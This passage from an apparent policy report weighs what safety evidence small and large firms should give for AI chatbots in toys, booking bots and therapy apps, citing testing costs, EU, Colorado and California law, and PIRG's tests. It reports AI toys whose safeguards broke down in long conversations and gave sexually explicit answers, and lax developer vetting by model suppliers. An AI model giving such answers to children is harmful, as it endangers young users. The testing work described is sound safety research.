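The other side can reply that many small firms together reach a lot of children, and that a law excusing every small toymaker might exempt most of the market. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports a Common Sense Media survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8, in which 15% had already bought an AI toy or something similar and another 10% definitely planned to. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that campaigners found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site.

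Part of the disagreement disappears if stronger claims require more evidence. By the rule of three, Alder can claim a failure rate below 1% after 300 conversations without a failure, and a large firm can claim one below 0.1% after 3,000. Neither needs an exemption, because the small firm makes a weaker claim. This rule doesn't cover a firm that sells a dangerous bear and makes no safety claim, so severe harms need a minimum standard that applies to every firm.

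### What evidence costs in 2026

Certification prices vary widely. In 2025, the UK's basic Cyber Essentials certificate cost £320 plus VAT for organisations with fewer than ten employees and £600 for large ones, but it covers office computers, not what an AI system says. For high-risk AI, the European Commission estimated in 2021 that verification would cost suppliers €3,000 to €7,500 per system, on top of €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements. Those figures assume an average system worth about €170,000, and they seem low compared with the cost of building a quality management system from scratch.

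Outside testing is affordable for small firms, though it costs more than most would like. Many pairs of deployers and testers in Singapore's pilot, which became the Sandbox, spent 50 to 100 hours on a test. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $7,500 to $15,000.

A firm can run its own test for far less. It could run 300 conversations of 40 turns each, with an AI system playing the child. The toy's model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, so it uses roughly 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that suppliers charge for) per conversation, and the simulated child uses about the same number. The total is 60 million tokens, which cost $120 at an assumed $2 per million. Paying someone $50 an hour to spend five hours checking the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest adds $250, so the whole test costs about $370, plus a little for automated grading.

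Capable AI agents have made some testing much cheaper. An agent can write the test software, vary the conversations, run them overnight and do the first round of grading. Few toymakers could have paid people to hold 300 long conversations after every update. But someone still has to check the agent's grading, and a simulated four-year-old may not talk much like a real one. Typed tests also skip the microphone, so they miss whatever the bear does when it mishears a child.

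The fixed-cost argument is now weak for self-run tests but still fairly strong for certificates and outside experts. Self-run tests are cheap and would catch many faults. R.J. Cross of PIRG said in a statement published by Fairplay that many of the faults her team found "could have been easily spotted" if toymakers had looked harder.

### How laws treat size

The EU's AI Act gives small firms relief mainly on paperwork and penalties. They can file simplified technical documentation, pay lower assessment fees and get priority access to *regulatory sandboxes*, where authorities supervise the testing of new products. For the most serious breaches, a large company risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A small firm risks the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €1 million would be fined at most €70,000.

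The Act gives small firms much less leeway on safety itself. A provider of high-risk AI may scale its quality system to its size, but must still respect the "degree of rigour" needed to comply. Some prohibitions apply to firms of any size, such as the ban Brookings cites on voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children.

Colorado's 2024 law would have spared deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from its heaviest duties if they didn't train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. That law never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, which applies from 1 January 2027, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Alston & Bird note that the new law has no exemption for small deployers.

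This is less tough on small firms than it sounds, because Colorado also dropped the duties that had made an exemption attractive. Deployers no longer have to run risk-management programmes or do impact assessments. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), they must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, such as one about a job, loan or home. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the AI's part in it. The deployer must also offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may let a small firm do less.

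Whether the Colorado law covers a product depends on the decisions it is used to make. The law doesn't cover routine scheduling or customer-service triage, and it wouldn't cover a talking toy bear. Deployers of covered systems must keep compliance records, which may include version numbers and change logs, for three years. From 2028 the attorney general must also report every year how many firms got a chance to cure a violation and how many failed to, which Texas doesn't require.

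California went furthest for toys. Under a law signed on 10 September 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), "no person" may make or sell a toy that includes a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and excludes bots used only for customer service. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* presents the ban as a pause while lawmakers write safety standards.

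The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban is too broad and discourages innovation. The ban does treat Alder and Birch identically, so neither can earn the right to sell in California by testing well while it lasts. This is a real drawback, but it is easier to accept while there is no agreed test for such toys.

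### Could model suppliers check their customers?

A model supplier could spread the cost of a good test over thousands of deployers. In March 2026 PIRG investigated how much suppliers ask developers before letting them build a children's product. Its researchers signed up for developer access as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." (da Costa, 2026, *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*), recorded what each supplier asked, and then used their access to build a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear.

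Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG built its bear on three of the platforms, taking under 15 minutes on each.

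OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, but OpenAI lets several toymakers use its models and holds them responsible for keeping minors safe. Google forbids developers to put its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys advertised online as using them. (The advertisements may be wrong, of course.)

PIRG's test is strong evidence about sign-up, because a company with "AI Toy" in its name should have prompted a question. It is weaker evidence about what happens later, because PIRG didn't put a toy bear on sale to see whether a supplier would notice. OpenAI told PIRG that it uses automated filters (classifiers) to detect harm to minors and acts against developers who break its rules, but it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings.

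A model's supplier can usually see the deployer's instructions, the conversation, the model version and the account that pays. An instruction such as "you are a friendly bear talking to a young child" is easy to spot. The supplier can't see what the deployer's own filter removes afterwards, what parents complain about, or what the product says when it runs on a competitor's model. It may not know who the deployer is if the traffic comes through another company, and it sees nothing when someone runs a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

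When PIRG asked in March, OpenAI said that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. OpenAI didn't explain the discrepancy. Landymore's possible explanations include a false claim by FoloToy, a new account under another name, and the use of one of OpenAI's downloadable models.

Suppliers could still help at little expense. They could ask every developer whether the product is for children, and require a test report before giving full access to those who say yes. A developer could lie, but that would give the supplier a specific false statement to act on. Suppliers could also provide a standard set of test conversations, which would cut a small firm's costs without lowering the standard of evidence. Because suppliers earn money from every conversation, their approval shouldn't replace a review by someone who doesn't.

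### When silence reveals bad news

Perhaps nobody needs to demand evidence, because buyers could assume the worst of firms that offer none. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this argument in separate papers in 1981.

Suppose five toymakers sell bears that would be worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 to a parent who knew how safe each one was. If nobody publishes test results, parents pay the average, $60. The makers of the two best bears can charge more by publishing. Parents then work out that the remaining three bears are worth $40 on average, so the maker of the $60 bear publishes too. The maker of the $40 bear follows for the same reason. Only the maker of the $20 bear stays silent, so parents can tell that its bear is the worst. Economists call this *unravelling*.

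Unravelling can stop early when proof is expensive. If a credible test costs $35,000 and each firm sells 35,000 bears, the test costs $1 per bear and unravelling proceeds as before. If each firm sells only 1,000, the test costs $35 per bear. When every firm is silent, parents pay $60 for a bear. The maker of the $100 bear still publishes, because it keeps $65 after the cost of the test. Parents will then pay $50 for a bear from a silent firm. The maker of the $80 bear would keep only $45 by publishing, so it stays silent, and parents can't tell its bear from the worse ones. Silence from a small firm is therefore weaker evidence of a bad product than silence from a large one.

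The argument also depends on buyers noticing when information is missing, and many don't. The economist Alan Mathios found that the fattiest salad dressings lost sales when the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Most of these dressings had not listed their fat content before. If shoppers had already assumed that unlabeled dressings were high in fat, the new labels would have had little effect on sales.

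Finally, Grossman and Milgrom assume that sellers know how good their products are, but Birch never tested its bear.

A shop could fix the second problem almost for free by putting the same line on every listing, such as "Safety tests of this chatbot: none supplied". The firm wouldn't have to run a test, but parents would see that it hadn't provided one.

### A scale of evidence

The scale below is this report's proposal, not an official standard. Each level normally adds to the ones above it in the table. The costs are either the rough estimates given earlier or similar guesses.

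| Level | What the firm provides | Rough cost | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare statement | The fault, the version and the date of the fix | Almost nothing | Everything except that the firm said it |
| 2. Disclosed method | A test report with all results | About $400 for 300 conversations | The firm graded its own work |
| 3. Retest by the person who complained | The repaired product, and freedom to publish | One bear and a few hours | Other faults, and rare failures |
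| 4. Independent review | Records and access for an outsider who helps choose the tests | $7,500 to $15,000 | Later versions |
| 5. Continuing monitoring | Logs, random checks, and retests after every change | A few hours a week for a small product | Failures that nobody detects |

The third level is cheap and can be surprisingly informative. In December 2025 Alilo, the maker of the Smart AI Bunny, said it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review and verification process" after PIRG's tests. Daily Voice reports that in PIRG's retest for its 2026 report, the bunny's safeguards again broke down in longer conversations and it gave sexually explicit answers. PIRG concluded that any fix Alilo had made was insufficient. Kumma's maker had also announced a review, but when PIRG tested Kumma for the same report, it cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats.

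The level of evidence to ask for should depend on how severe the harm would be. How many conversations to test, and how often to repeat the tests, should depend on the system's reach. A small firm can meet the required level in a different way, for instance by sharing a reviewer with other firms, but it shouldn't be held to a lower level because of its size.

### A booking bot, a toy and a therapy chatbot

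Suppose a restaurant's booking bot gets 1 booking in 100 wrong. If it takes 100 bookings a week, about one party a week will arrive to find no table. That is annoying, but the customer notices at once, and a confirmation message would catch most errors earlier. After a complaint, level 1 is enough, preferably with an invitation to try the bot again, and it would be unreasonable to ask the restaurant for an independent review.

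The owner would need much stronger evidence if the bot told customers which dishes contain nuts, because a wrong answer could kill someone, however small the restaurant is. The owner could pay for that evidence, but it would be simpler to have the kitchen answer allergy questions instead of the bot. Limiting the bot to a fixed set of booking options would enforce this, and would need less testing than instructing the bot not to answer.

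A *children's toy* that talks freely needs level 4 evidence before sale and level 5 afterwards, since families will miss most of its bad answers. A $10,000 review adds $20 to the price of each bear if Alder sells 500, and $2 if it sells 5,000. If Alder can't afford that, it could share the cost with other toymakers or sell a bear that only tells recorded stories. When money is short, narrowing the product is better than weakening the test. The campaigners who wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 similarly asked that chatbot toys stay off sale until independent testing shows they are safe.

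A *therapy chatbot* needs the strongest evidence of the three, even if it has only 40 users, because some of them will be in crisis. Clinicians should design and grade the tests, since a reviewer who is good at testing toys may not recognise a dangerous reply to a suicidal adult. The incident log will be little help at first. If the chatbot has ten crisis conversations in a year and mishandles 1 in 20, there is a 60% chance that the year will pass without a failure.

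California will require some of this where children are involved. From July 2027, SB 1119 will require operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to CalMatters. Many therapy chatbots would probably count as companion chatbots. But the audit reports will be confidential, as GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) notes, so a family choosing a chatbot will still have to ask the operator for its evidence.

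Being small helps with monitoring. If a firm has 40 users, a clinician can read every flagged conversation the same day, which no company with a million users could manage. A firm that can't pay for a clinician could still offer a mood diary or appointment reminders, but it shouldn't offer therapy.
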